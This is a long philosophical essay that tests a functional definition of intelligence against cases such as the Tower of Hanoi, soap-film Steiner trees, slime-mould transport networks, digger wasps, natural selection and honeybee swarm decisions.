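# Is intelligence the application of faculties to find or improve a solution to a problem?

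## The proposed definition and how to test it

Intelligence is a broad name for the abilities that people, other animals and perhaps machines use to make sense of a situation and work out what to do about it. Psychologists, biologists and computer scientists have never agreed on a definition, partly because they want to compare such different things. A definition based on school-style tests is of little use to someone who studies crows, and one that mentions brains excludes computer programs regardless of what they do.

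One proposal avoids both restrictions by defining intelligence as the application of faculties to find or improve a solution to a problem. The wording has no known author, but others have proposed similar definitions. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky wrote of "the ability to solve hard problems", the psychologist Lightner Witmer in 1922 tied intelligence to problems that are new to the person solving them, and AI researchers have since written formal mathematical definitions. The proposed definition is functional, meaning it identifies intelligence by what a thing does, whatever the thing is made of. A brain could qualify, and in principle so could an ant colony or a committee. How many of these qualify depends on how strictly one reads the definition's main words, since each can be read loosely enough to include nearly everything or strictly enough to include rather little.

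### Faculties, and what it is to apply them

A faculty is a power of a mind or system, such as memory, perception or reasoning, that can serve many ends. Thomas Reid, in *Essays on the Intellectual Powers of Man* (1785), reserved the word for natural powers that belong to the mind's constitution, and used "habits" for powers acquired by use, exercise or study. By his definition, a mathematician's memory is a faculty but her command of algebra is a habit. This seems too strict, since the thinking that people most admire depends heavily on acquired powers. On the loosest reading, any power would count as a faculty, including the strength of an arm.

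In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) imagines an ordinary person inside a robot of enormous strength, speed and precision. The person would solve many problems better with the robot than without it, yet nobody would think the robot had made them more intelligent. Chen uses the example against definitions that equate intelligence with problem-solving ability. The proposed definition can handle this case if "faculties" excludes physical abilities, because the extra success comes from the robot's limbs and so doesn't show greater intelligence.

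*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), lists ten cognitive faculties to test in AI systems. The list falls between the two extremes. It defines each faculty by what a system can accomplish and leaves the mechanism open. Eight of the faculties are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, social cognition and problem solving, are composites that use several building blocks together. The paper describes problem solving as the ability to find effective solutions to problems in particular domains.

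That last entry is nearly the same as the proposed definition, so if the DeepMind list is right, the definition describes only one part of intelligence. Burnell and colleagues offer their list as a practical starting point for evaluation, so it cannot settle the matter alone. A defender can also reply that the other faculties matter to intelligence only because they help with problems, and that getting on with people means solving problems they pose. But the word "problem" excludes less with each activity that the defender redescribes as problem solving.

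"Applying" is also ambiguous, though less obviously. When a bright light comes on, the pupil narrows. A power of the visual system has operated usefully, but the person has not applied it to anything. Read loosely, "applying" means only that a power is at work and contributes to the result. The strict reading adds that a goal guides its use, so that with a different goal the same power would have worked differently.

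### What a problem is

The standard account of problems comes from Herbert Simon and Allen Newell's *Human Problem Solving*. It describes a solver as searching a problem space, which consists of the states the solver could reach and the moves between them. Posing a problem in this sense requires a starting state, a set of permitted moves and a test for whether a state is the goal.

Their smallest example is the Tower of Hanoi. There are three pegs, and on the left-hand one sits a pyramid of discs with the largest at the bottom. The player moves one disc at a time, may never place a disc on a smaller one, and has to get the whole pyramid onto another peg, say the right-hand one. Since each disc can be on any of three pegs, and size fixes the order on a peg, three discs allow 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 arrangements. The player can proceed like this:

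1. Small disc to the right-hand peg.
2. Middle disc to the centre.
3. Small disc to the centre, on top of the middle one.
4. Large disc to the right.
5. Small disc to the left.
6. Middle disc to the right, on top of the large one.
7. Small disc to the right.

Nobody can do it in fewer than seven moves. Before the large disc can move, the other two must be stacked on one peg, out of its way, which takes three moves. Moving the large disc takes at least one, and putting the other two back on top of it takes three more.

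The Tower of Hanoi has 81 arrangements with four discs and 243 with five. Those numbers are small, but Simon and Newell report that the five-disc version is very difficult for most people until they find the right method. The method is to treat clearing everything off the largest disc as a smaller puzzle of the same kind, which itself contains a smaller one. Someone who knows this can move a tower of any height without hesitating. A problem, as defined here, is a gap between a present state and a wanted one that a person doesn't already know how to close. The five-disc tower is therefore a problem for a beginner but not for someone who knows the method.

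Simon and Newell mark this dependence on the solver by separating the task environment, the task as an all-knowing observer would describe it, from the problem space, the task as a particular solver represents it. The two can differ greatly. Suppose a tennis club wants to pair 109 entrants in a knock-out tournament so that they play as few matches as possible. A solver who starts comparing possible draws will never finish, but one who notices that every match eliminates exactly one player, and that 108 players have to go, sees that every draw takes 108 matches. Critics objected that the theory explains what people do only once they have a problem space, not how they form one, and Simon and Newell conceded that they had only fragmentary answers.

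A loose reading of "problem" ignores the solver, so any process that ends in a state an onlooker could describe as a goal counts as solving one. Schroeder (2024) points out in *Theoretical Unification of the Fractured Aspects of Information* that a falling stone follows a path that satisfies the principle of least action, so in a sense it optimises its trajectory, yet it is hard to accept that stones are intelligent. The strict reading excludes the stone because there is no state that the stone wants. But applying that reading to a colony or a program requires establishing what it wants, which is also hard.

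### Finding a solution, improving one, carrying one out

Schroeder's larger complaint is that neither "problem" nor "solution" has a clear, objective meaning. He gives the example of the Gordian knot, which Alexander the Great cuts with his sword in the popular story. In the version that Schroeder credits to Plutarch and Arrian, Alexander instead pulls out a pin, exposes the ends of the rope and unties the knot. Whether the sword stroke was a solution depends on whether the task was to free the cart or to undo the knot, which the story doesn't make entirely clear. Mathematicians have also changed their minds about what counts as a correct proof, and something one culture values as wisdom may seem stupid to another. Schroeder concludes that describing intelligence as proficiency in problem solving is meaningless.

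That goes too far, because the test in the Tower of Hanoi is precise. The knot shows that someone has to fix the test, and that anyone who calls something a solution should say which test it passed and who set it. Strictly, then, a solution is a state that passes a test fixed beforehand, though the word can also be read loosely to mean whatever makes the difficulty go away.

The words "or improve" extend the definition to work that has no definite end. Suppose a player solves the problem by moving the three discs to the right-hand peg in eleven moves. If she then finds a way to do it in seven, she has improved the solution, and it cannot be improved further. A bus timetable may work from the first day, but nobody will ever prove that it is the best possible. A planner who takes ten minutes off the average journey has surely used her intelligence, although the town already had a solution.

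Judging improvement requires a measure, and the measure can be misleading. Simon and Newell describe the simplest guide to a search as a test for whether one is getting warmer, like the rule of always stepping upward when climbing a hill. An obvious test for the Tower of Hanoi is to count the discs on the right-hand peg. Over the seven moves above, the count runs 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3. The third move lowers the count, and a player who refused every such move would be stuck at that point, moving the middle disc back and forth forever. It also matters whether the solver can tell better from worse. A loose reading of "improve" includes any change that turns out well, even by luck, while a strict reading requires the solver to compare the results and keep the better one.

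"Find" can also be read loosely or strictly. A child who copies the seven moves from a sheet of paper gets the tower to the right place, but has only carried out a solution that somebody else found. Some critics took the strict reading further and held that once a person has chosen how to represent a task, the real problem solving is over and the rest is execution. Simon and Newell had evidence against this: people who have solved one chess problem or one letters-for-digits puzzle already have a problem space for the next, yet they do not find the next one trivial. Searching a familiar problem space therefore still counts as finding a solution.

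### Having an ability and using it

The difficulties so far have been about where to draw lines. Another comes from the definition's grammar, which makes intelligence an activity. Nobody thinks that a mathematician stops being intelligent when she falls into a dreamless sleep. But she isn't applying her faculties to any problem then, so the proposed definition, taken literally, implies that she isn't intelligent again until she wakes.

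The word "applying" in the proposed definition makes intelligence a kind of activity, but people who call someone intelligent usually mean that the person has a lasting ability. Reid distinguished a power from its operation, or, in the usual terms, a capacity from its exercise. Every operation implies a power, he wrote, but a power does not imply the operation, since a man may have the power to walk while he is sitting down. Reid also held that a strict definition must give the kind of thing being defined and then the difference that marks it off from other things of that kind. The proposed definition gets the kind wrong. People do also speak of an intelligent answer or an intelligent move, but Schroeder takes such phrases as shorthand for a judgement about the agent who produced it.

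A second mathematician is awake and has spent ten years on a conjecture without proving it. Whether those years count as intelligence depends on what "to find" means. If it means that the activity must produce a solution, her ten years of hard thought contained no intelligence, which is absurd. If it means only that the activity must aim at a solution, her work counts, but so does the work of a crank who spends ten years trying to square the circle with ruler and compass, which is provably impossible. The crank applies faculties to a problem as earnestly as she does. They differ in how well they apply them, which the proposed definition doesn't mention.

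In ordinary usage, intelligence comes in degrees. People say that one colleague is more intelligent than another, or that a dog is quite intelligent for a dog. Chen, following the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, distinguishes concepts that sort things into classes (warm or not warm), rank them (warmer) or measure them (25 degrees). As worded, the proposed definition only sorts things into classes. The natural repair is to read it as describing the exercise of an ability, and to define intelligence as the ability to apply faculties well in finding or improving solutions to problems. Under this definition, a sleeping person and the unlucky mathematician can still count as intelligent, but someone has to set the standard for applying faculties well.

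### Counterexamples and explications

Philosophers usually test a definition by looking for counterexamples, which come in two kinds. If the definition states a necessary condition, a single intelligent thing that fails to meet it refutes the claim. The sleeping mathematician is a counterexample of this kind to the literal wording. If the definition states a sufficient condition, a counterexample is something that meets it but is plainly not intelligent. The falling stone would be one, on the loosest reading of "problem" and "faculties".

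The method works poorly when the definition's words can be read in more than one way. A defender can read "problem" strictly when someone brings up a stone and loosely when someone brings up a honeybee, and so avoid every counterexample. The remedy is to settle the reading first and accept what follows from it, including the unwelcome cases.

Carnap judged definitions more forgivingly. An explication, in his sense, replaces a vague everyday concept with a more exact one that serves the same purposes better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* supplement on Carnap lists his four criteria. The new concept should be similar enough to the old one to replace it in most of its uses. It should also be exact, fruitful (which mostly means that it helps people state general laws or connect different fields), and as simple as the other three criteria allow. All four are matters of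 degree, and Carnap held that one explication can be more satisfactory than another for a given purpose, but never simply correct.

His example was "fish". In everyday use, the word once covered more or less any animal that lives in the sea, including whales and seals. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept that excludes mammals. If counterexamples were the test, whales would have refuted the new definition from the start, but it succeeded as an explication because it served biology much better and still fitted most of the things people called fish. A definition can, however, depart too far from ordinary use. Chen remarks that one could define intelligence as the time a person takes to run 100 metres, which would be exact and simple but useless, because it has so little to do with what anyone means by the word.

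Chen also applies the four tests to a similar definition, intelligence as the ability to solve complex problems. This definition does well on simplicity, but its record on fruitfulness is mixed. Chen cites a meta-analysis by Stadler and colleagues that found a correlation of 0.43 between scores on complex problem-solving tests and IQ tests, so the two are related but far from interchangeable. The complex-problem definition does worst on exactness, because what is complex for one solver can be easy for another. The proposed definition avoids that vagueness by leaving out "complex", but it then seems to let in trivial tasks, such as using scissors. The strict reading of "problem" helps exclude such tasks, because an adult who already knows how to use scissors has no problem to solve.

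Peter Strawson, a philosopher of ordinary language, objected that explication changes the subject instead of answering the original question. Carnap replied that questions in ordinary language are often difficult because the language is vague, and that restating them more exactly removes the difficulty. Strawson's objection has some force here. Someone who asks whether an ant colony is intelligent, and is told that it is under a new definition, may reasonably feel that she has learned only about the definition. The two methods therefore work best together. Counterexamples show where the proposed definition departs from ordinary judgement, and Carnap's criteria help to decide whether the departure is worth making, as it was with the whale.

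### Four questions for each case

Applied to a particular organism, group or machine, the definition comes down to four questions.

1. Is there a problem, and whose is it? An onlooker can describe almost any process as working towards a goal. What needs showing is that something wants the end state and lacks a ready way to reach it, and that the something is the thing under discussion, as opposed to its designer or the scientist watching it.

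2. Which faculties are applied, and by what bearer? The bearer is whatever one ascribes the intelligence to: a person, a colony, a team, a program. The choice can change the verdict. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing an AI system as a whole, together with its built-in tools, and admit that this is rather like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when someone hands them a calculator.

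3. Is a solution found or improved, or only carried out? If the solution was there beforehand, in a rule book or an inherited routine, the intelligence may belong to whoever or whatever put it there, if it belongs anywhere.

4. Do people who know the case call it intelligent, and why? Their verdict is the evidence for similarity to ordinary use. Their reasons are often worth more than the verdict, since two people may both call a thing intelligent when one is impressed by the result and the other by the way it came about, and only one of those reasons may have anything to do with solving problems.

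## Slime moulds, birds' nests and natural selection

A falling stone is easy to rule out as intelligent, because its fall doesn't answer a question anyone had asked. Soap films are a harder case, because they sometimes settle into the right answer to a question that mathematicians find difficult. If reaching a solution is enough for intelligence, soap films should count as intelligent.

### Soap films between pegs

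A Steiner tree is the shortest network of straight lines joining a set of points on a flat surface, where the lines may meet at extra junctions between the points. Nobody knows a method of finding one that stays fast as the number of points grows. According to old computer-science folklore, a soap film can find one in seconds. If someone fixes pegs between two parallel glass plates to mark the points, dips the plates into soapy water and lifts them out, a film stretches from peg to peg. The film's energy rises with its area, so surface tension shortens the network until it can shorten no further. Bringsjord and Taylor's *P=NP* (2004) uses these films to argue that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, which most specialists think is false.

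The computer scientist Scott Aaronson at first took their paper for a parody. A contributor to an online discussion offered to bet that nobody could cite an experiment in which soap films failed to form the shortest network. Aaronson couldn't find one, so he ran his own and described it in *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* (2005). He used two glass plates, eight inches by nine, with inch-long pieces of copper rod as pegs, and tried layouts of three to seven pegs. With three or four pegs, the film usually settled into the shortest network, but not always, and failure became more likely as he added pegs. Dipping the same layout twice could produce two different networks. Some films contained a triangular bubble, which no Steiner tree can have, and some left a peg unconnected. Others started in a poor arrangement and slowly moved towards a better one, which could take around ten seconds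 even with four or five pegs.

Four pegs at the corners of a 4 cm by 3 cm rectangle show how a film gets stuck. Two networks are stable, each with a short bridge in the middle and two arms running from each end of it to the corners. If the bridge is parallel to the long sides, the network measures about 9.20 cm, the shortest possible. If it is parallel to the short sides, the network measures about 9.93 cm. To get from the worse network to the better one, the bridge would have to shrink to a point, leaving the four arms in an X that measures 10 cm. Surface tension doesn't lengthen the film, so it stays at 9.93 cm. Aaronson compares this to a rock in a mountain crevice, which could reach lower ground by first rolling up and then down, but doesn't. The Tower of Hanoi player who refuses every backward step gets stuck in the same way.

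Missing the shortest network doesn't by itself disqualify soap films as problem solvers, since people miss it too and still count as solvers. More importantly, the problem was Aaronson's, not the film's. A film rests at 9.93 cm because the forces on it balance there, so it has failed only at what Aaronson wanted it to do.

### How a slime mould connects its food

*Physarum polycephalum*, a slime mould, is a better candidate because it is alive and has to eat. Researchers are interested in its plasmodium form, a single large cell that creeps over surfaces in search of food. A network of tubes inside it carries nutrients and chemical signals.

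*A mathematical model for adaptive transport network in path finding* (Tero, Kobayashi and Nakagaki, 2007) explains how the tubes change. Fibres in the body contract about once every two minutes, pushing fluid back and forth through the tubes. Fast flow drags on the wall of a tube, which probably aligns its fibres and widens the tube. A wider tube offers less resistance, so more fluid passes through it and it widens further. A tube with little flow shrinks and eventually vanishes. Dead ends vanish first, because fluid cannot flow through them. Where two tubes join the same two pieces of food, the same pressure drives more fluid through the shorter one, and the longer one tends to disappear.

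In their model, the flow through a tube is Q = D × P / L, where P is the difference in pressure between its ends, L is its length, and D, the conductivity, measures how easily fluid passes. D changes at the rate f(Q) − D, so flow builds the tube up and lack of flow lets it decay. The outcome depends on f, which describes how strongly a tube responds to flow. Suppose that f(Q) = Q, the simplest case, and that two tubes with lengths of 10 and 11 units connect the same two food sources. The conductivity of the first grows at a proportional rate of P/10 − 1 and that of the second at P/11 − 1. The first rate is always higher, so the shorter tube outlasts the longer one, however thin it was at the start.

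With a steeper response, the tubes' initial widths can determine which path survives. Tero and his co-authors ran the model with f(Q) = Q^1.2 on a maze that included a choice between paths of 18.164 and 19.000 units. The shorter path won when the tubes began about equally wide, but the longer path survived when the shorter one's conductivity began at roughly half the usual level. With exponents below 1, both paths survived. The biological evidence was too rough to determine the exponent for the real organism, but the model, at least, can get stuck on a longer path, much as a soap film does.

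In *Intelligence: Maze-solving by an amoeboid organism* (2000), Nakagaki and colleagues let a plasmodium fill a labyrinth on a plain agar gel, then placed food at two points. The parts in the dead ends shrank first, then the longer of the competing tubes, until a single tube joined the food by the shortest route. The plasmodium occupied every corridor before the food arrived, so it did not explore the maze, and a follow-up paper, *Path finding by tube morphogenesis in an amoeboid organism* (2001), describes the process as selection from existing possibilities. Elimination is still a valid way to search, and a person who shaded in the dead ends of a printed maze until only one route remained would be solving it. However, NPR's *slime mould smarts* (2000) reported that slime mould experts found the result "far from remarkable".

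Designing a transport network, unlike finding the shortest route through a maze, means trading one merit against another. Tero, Takagi and colleagues (2010), in *Rules for Biologically Inspired Adaptive Network Design*, tested *Physarum* on this kind of task. They built an arena 17 cm wide in the shape of the land around Tokyo, put 36 pieces of food where the cities are, and placed a small plasmodium at Tokyo. It spread over most of the land and then thinned out, and after 26 hours a network of thicker tubes linked the food. In some runs the researchers lit the areas representing mountains and lakes, because *Physarum* avoids bright light.

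They compared the results with the real railway on three measures. The first was the total length of the network, as a multiple of the shortest tree that links the cities directly, without extra junctions. This was about 1.8 for the railway and averaged 1.75 for the slime mould over 21 runs, with a standard deviation of 0.30. The second was the average distance between pairs of cities along the network, relative to the same tree, which was 0.85 for both. The railway did better on the third measure, resistance to faults. Only 4% of single breaks would cut off part of it, against about 14% for the slime moulds with lit-up mountains and 20% for those without.

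These are good compromises, and the tubes formed with no central control. But the railway is not a correct answer against which to judge the slime mould, and the networks varied a good deal from run to run. With suitable settings, the team's mathematical model also beat both on the ratio of fault resistance to total length, scoring 0.7 where the railway and the slime mould scored about 0.5. If producing a good network were enough for intelligence, the model, a few equations run on a computer, would be more intelligent than the slime mould and the railway's planners.

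It is less clear whether tube growth is a faculty. Evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, in *Unraveling the Enigma of Human Intelligence*, call part of an organism computational if natural selection shaped it to detect changes and to regulate something else in response. The outer cells of a dead tree stump swell in the rain and squeeze the inner ones, but they don't regulate anything, and neither does surface tension in a soap film. Tube growth seems to pass their test, since it responds to flow and adjusts the supply of food, and a plasmodium with inefficient tubes would presumably starve sooner.

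The slime mould's ability to adjust its tubes also works in a maze, with two pieces of food or with 36, and under uneven light, so it isn't limited to one situation. Still, it serves one general end, transport. On the strict reading of "applying", a goal has to guide the ability, and the account of the tubes leaves no room for one. They widen where fluid flows, as a pupil narrows when a light comes on.

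### Whose problem it is

A hungry plasmodium benefits from finding food, whereas a soap film gains nothing from being short. But finding the shortest route through the labyrinth was Nakagaki's problem, and we need some way to tell what a slime mould wants before we can say it was the slime mould's problem too.

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) describes three ways to predict what a thing will do. From the physical stance, one works out its behaviour from its physical makeup and the laws of physics. From the design stance, one assumes that it will work as designed, which is how people predict what an alarm clock will do without opening it. From the intentional stance, one treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act to get what it wants. On Dennett's view, if this last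 strategy reliably predicts much of a thing's behaviour, the thing really does have beliefs and desires.

The strategy works on people and most mammals, and Dennett also applies it to much simpler organisms and even to lightning. He says that a clam that believes there is danger nearby keeps its shell closed until it is convinced that the danger has passed, and that gardeners in places with late spring storms should plant apple varieties that are cautious about concluding that spring has come. An electrician once told him that lightning always wants the best way to the ground but can be tricked into taking second-best paths. By this test a slime mould may well have a problem, because someone who assumes that it wants food and short connections can predict the outcome of the maze without knowing anything about fluid flow.

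Critics complain that this makes whether something has a problem depend on the observer. The philosopher Stephen Stich says in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) that any object counts as an intentional system if people can usefully predict its behaviour by assuming that it will behave rationally. How useful that assumption is depends on who is making the prediction. Andy Matuschak's notes in *Rich Sutton*, on an AI researcher who borrowed Dennett's idea, give the example of a thermostat. A resident does best to think of it as trying to keep the rooms warm, while a technician repairing it does better to think about its parts. It would be strange if the thermostat stopped having a problem when the technician arrived. The same would apply to people, since an observer who could calculate the physics of every nerve cell would not need to consider their wants to predict their behaviour.

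Dennett answers that the patterns are real even if one has to take the intentional stance to see them. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an essay on his position, explains that no observer-independent fact settles whether something is an agent, but that how well the stance predicts its behaviour for a given observer is an objective matter. This answers the objection that any attribution of agency is as good as another, but it does little to exclude lightning.

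Jonathan Bennett, a philosopher broadly on Dennett's side, wanted a stricter rule. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett (1993) argues that we should say an animal wants something only when this unites episodes that have nothing else in common. Suppose a sea creature waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it meets a certain chemical in the water. The chemical explains everything the creature does, so saying that it wants food adds nothing. Now suppose an animal gets food in many different ways, after many different sights and smells. These episodes share no single stimulus or movement, but each was likely to bring food, so on Bennett's rule we can say that the animal wants food.

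This seems the better test for the proposed definition, because the result depends on the behaviour rather than on what is convenient for the observer. Thermostats fail it, and so do the tubes of a slime mould, since one rule about flow accounts for both the maze and the Tokyo map. Describing a plasmodium by this rule and describing it as wanting the shortest connection could even lead to different predictions in an experiment. If it began with a thick tube on the long route and a thin one on the short route, an observer who thought it wanted the shortest connection would expect the short route to survive, but under the model with a steep response, the long one could survive instead. Bennett adds that this is a matter of degree, and a whole plasmodium, which also forages and avoids light, may do slightly better than its tubes.

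### Nests, reefs and inherited routines

Birds pass Bennett's test far more easily than slime moulds do, and a nest solves a real problem for the bird. The doubt is whether the bird found this solution. Minsky discusses this in the section *Intelligence* of *The Society of Mind*, in a dialogue with an imagined critic. He defines intelligence as the ability to solve hard problems. The critic replies that building the pyramids took a lot of human intelligence, yet tiny coral animals build on an even larger scale, and asks whether they must be intelligent too.

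Minsky replies that these animals only seem to solve the problems. No individual bird discovers a way to fly, and no oriole or beaver works out how to make a nest or a dam. They use procedures that evolution built into their brains. In terms of the proposed definition, a nesting oriole only carries out a solution, like the child who copies the Tower of Hanoi moves.

Cosmides and Tooby would still call the oriole's machinery intelligent, in the sense of dedicated intelligence, which is a system's ability to solve a fixed set of problems it is well designed for. They think people confuse this with improvisational intelligence, the ability to improvise solutions to new problems, which needs components that can exploit temporary or new conditions. People ordinarily use the word "intelligence" for both. They admire the intelligence of a bat's sonar, and even of a rice cooker that detects when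 the rice is done.

Dedicated intelligence can be very simple. A tick waits in a tree until it smells butyric acid, which mammals give off, and then lets go. Its smell receptors are linked directly to its motor nerves, and it usually lands on an animal whose blood it can drink. As Cosmides and Tooby stress, the tick doesn't represent a goal anywhere. Their definition doesn't require it to, or even require a brain. Dedicated intelligence can also be sophisticated. A desert ant searching for food far from home keeps track of its turns and distances and returns in a straight line. Both simple and sophisticated mechanisms can misfire outside the circumstances that shaped them, as when a male robin attacks a tuft of red feathers as though it were a rival.

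Only improvisational intelligence clearly fits the strict reading of "find". Dedicated intelligence fits the definition if working out a particular answer by an inherited method counts as finding a solution. That reading isn't unreasonable, since an ant inherits its method of navigating but its genes don't specify the way home from its current position. Minsky's reply works for the general design of a nest or a dam, but less well for the decisions an animal makes while using it.

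### The digger wasp

One anecdote has persuaded many philosophers and cognitive scientists that insects make no such decisions. A female digger wasp of the genus *Sphex* stocks her burrow with a paralysed cricket for her young to eat. She leaves the cricket at the entrance, goes inside as if to check the burrow, then comes out and pulls the cricket in. If someone moves it a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and goes inside again. The engineer Dean Wooldridge wrote in 1963 that this once happened forty times, and that the wasp never thought of pulling the cricket straight in. Dennett and Douglas Hofstadter made the passage famous, and Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that looks intelligent but is only mechanical.

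Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the anecdote to its source and found that it leaves out some of the results. The French naturalist Henri Fabre, who published the experiment in 1879, did move one wasp's cricket forty times. But when he tried another colony of the same species, the wasps dragged the cricket straight in after two or three trials. George and Elizabeth Peckham repeated the test in America, and their wasp stopped making the extra visit after four displacements on one day and seven on another. Keijzer thinks that Wooldridge took the story from a popular biology book of 1931. That book mentions the Peckhams' result in the same paragraph, but Wooldridge omitted it.

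Later studies were also mixed. The most thorough, by Jane Brockmann in 1985, tested 31 wasps by moving the prey to up to fifteen different places around the entrance. Twelve wasps repeated the visit all fifteen times, ten eventually pulled the prey in without another visit, five gave up looking for it, and four did not finish for other reasons. So the repetition is common but far from universal. It may not be stupid either. Brockmann argued that prey can easily get stuck if the wasp pulls it in from the wrong position, and Walter Teschner noticed in 1959 that some wasps need the trip inside to turn round.

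Teschner also watched a wasp, number 91, that was nesting on a steep sandy slope. Six times she brought her caterpillar up to the entrance, turned round, and failed to grab it in time. On the seventh attempt she held it by the middle instead of the front, hauled it to a point above the opening, braked it with her legs while she turned, and pulled it in. On the strict reading, that looks very much like finding a solution, but it is one observation of one wasp, and she may have been lucky.

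Oi, Moreno-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing the nesting cycle of a progressive provisioning wasp*, studied the heath sand-wasp, which looks after up to nine burrows at once and brings each larva caterpillars as it needs them. They offered paralysed caterpillars to wasps that were about to inspect a burrow, and 22 out of 25 refused. Just after the inspection, often less than a minute later, 21 out of 25 accepted. The wasp evidently learns something inside the burrow that changes what she does next. The rule "inspect first, then feed" may well be inherited, but she has to find out whether a particular larva needs a caterpillar that day.

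Keijzer suspects people keep retelling the *Sphex* story partly because it suits both sides of an old argument. Those who think minds are special can contrast the wasp with humans, and those who think humans are machines can use it as a first step towards their view. The lesson for the proposed definition is that we can't tell from an animal's species whether it finds solutions or only carries them out, since the same wasp may do both in an afternoon.

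### Natural selection as a problem solver

If the oriole didn't work out how to build a nest, it seems that natural selection did, and Minsky's critic asks whether evolution must then be intelligent. Minsky says no, because people also use the word to emphasise speed and efficiency, and evolution is too slow. This reply is weak because the proposed definition doesn't mention speed. Engineers also already run variation and selection on computers to find designs. If slowness were all that kept evolution from being intelligent, the same process would become intelligent on a fast enough machine.

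Natural selection fits surprisingly well with the strict reading of "improve", which requires comparing results and keeping the better one. Cosmides and Tooby give the example of a more sensitive retina that arises by chance in one animal. It helps the animal notice predators sooner, so the animal leaves more offspring, as do those that inherit the retina, until the whole species has it. No one compares the retinas, but the difference in breeding success has the same effect. Better variants are kept systematically, even though mutations arise at random. In their view, a process can design something without foresight or intention, as long as the parts are there because of what they do.

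Does evolution have anything like faculties to apply? Watson and Szathmáry (2016) argue in *How Can Evolution Learn?* that it can learn, in a sense taken from mathematical learning theory. This theory shows how a long series of small adjustments can store knowledge of past experience that steers later behaviour towards good outcomes. They cite new results that formally link evolution to the same principles.

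The link is easiest to see in how bodies develop. Selection changes bodies and also how genes interact during growth, which determines what new variants a mutation is likely to produce. Suppose that over many generations animals did well when all four legs were about the same length. Selection would favour genes that make the legs grow in step. A later mutation would then tend to lengthen all four at once, which is far more likely to help than lengthening one. Past selection would have made later mutations more likely to be useful, even though genes have no foresight.

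Watson's university announced this work under the title *Is evolution more intelligent than we thought?* (2016). A later paper, *Evolution by natural induction* (2025), describes systems that can store and recall patterns, generalise from them and solve difficult problems with many constraints, even without any natural selection. According to the paper, networks of genes and whole ecosystems meet the basic conditions for this, and selection may sometimes act only as a memory for adaptations that arose this way.

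Burnell and colleagues include learning and memory in their list of cognitive faculties. If Watson and Szathmáry are right, an evolving population has a version of both, so anyone who says that evolution has no faculties needs to explain why these versions don't count. Watson and Szathmáry's evidence is mostly about what such systems can do in principle, and they offer their larger claims only as an opinion about what the new results might explain. But the claim is coherent, and a population's lack of a brain isn't enough to reject it, because the proposed definition is functional.

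The better objection is that evolution has no problem to solve. When birds eat insects, each insect has a problem, but the population doesn't want to survive, and selection doesn't want anything for it. A variant that breeds faster spreads even if it leaves the whole population worse off. Biologists can speak of evolution as solving "adaptive problems" because they look back at what increased reproduction and describe it as a goal. Bennett allows that evolution really does work enough like a thinking animal to make talk of Mother Nature's plans coherent. But results can come about in a similar way without anything wanting them. Learning wouldn't change this, because an evolving population could have an excellent memory without trying to do anything.

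### What "faculties" would have to mean

If a problem has to belong to something that wants something, the definition excludes the films, the tick and natural selection. Anyone who finds wants too obscure, or who accepts Dennett's generous way of ascribing them, will have to use the word "faculties" to exclude these cases instead. A faculty must then be a power that its possessor can direct to different ends as its goals change, not just a power that helps to produce good results, or even one that evolved by natural selection to do so.

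Human colour vision shows how this would work. The visual system corrects for changes in daylight, so a banana looks yellow at both noon and sunset. Cosmides and Tooby count this as dedicated machinery, and it fails under the sodium lamps of a car park, where cars of every colour look a muddy brown. Nobody directs the correction, but a person can use the resulting colours to choose fruit, match paint or read a map, so colour vision as a whole is a faculty. The tick's sense of smell, as described, leads to only one act, so it isn't a faculty, and neither is tube growth, for the same reason. A wasp's memory for burrows falls in between, depending on how many uses she can make of it.

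This reading classifies most cases the way people want, but it has two drawbacks. It excludes the desert ant's navigation, which many people would call intelligent, unless the ant can use it for something other than getting about. It also relies on something to direct the faculties. To use memory or vision for a new end, a bearer needs goals and some way of telling which power would serve them, and that is much of what people wanted a definition of intelligence to explain. Cosmides and Tooby regard it as a deep puzzle how improvisation is possible at all. They suggest that it arose when evolution bundled many dedicated systems together and added ways of controlling how information passes between them. If so, a person differs from a tick partly in the number of such systems and how they are connected, and there may be no sharp point at which mere machinery becomes a faculty.

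The reading also has an awkward consequence for children. A toddler learning the grammar of her first language probably doesn't represent grammar as a goal, and probably can't use the same power for anything else. If that power isn't a faculty, she learns grammar without intelligence, even though this is one of the most impressive things people do and linguists still struggle to describe it.

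## Ant colonies and honeybee swarms

A wasp or a slime mould has one body, so the faculties it applies and any solution it reaches belong to the same organism. When a honeybee swarm looks for a home, the faculties may belong to the bees and the solution to the swarm. The bees have the eyes and the memories, but the swarm moves into a particular tree, usually a good one, and perhaps no bee has compared that tree with the others. The proposed definition leaves open whether whatever applies the faculties must also find the solution.

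### How a swarm chooses a tree

In late spring or early summer, a strong honeybee colony divides. The queen leaves with about half the workers, and this swarm of up to 10,000 bees hangs from a branch while a few hundred scouts look for a hollow to live in. The biologist Thomas Seeley, Kirk Visscher and Kevin Passino describe the search in *Group Decision Making in Honey Bee Swarms* (American Scientist, 2006). Bees prefer a cavity of more than 20 litres with a small, south-facing entrance several metres above the ground. In one swarm that the team filmed, the scouts reported eleven sites and danced for about 16 hours over three days before settling on one.

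A scout that has found a site flies back and dances on the surface of the cluster. She runs forward while waggling her abdomen, then circles back and runs again. The angle of the run indicates the direction of the site, and its duration indicates the distance. The better the site, the more times she repeats this circuit. After her first visit to an excellent site she may perform 100 circuits or more, but after a mediocre one only about a dozen. Other scouts follow the dance, inspect the site themselves, and dance for it only if they also find it good enough.

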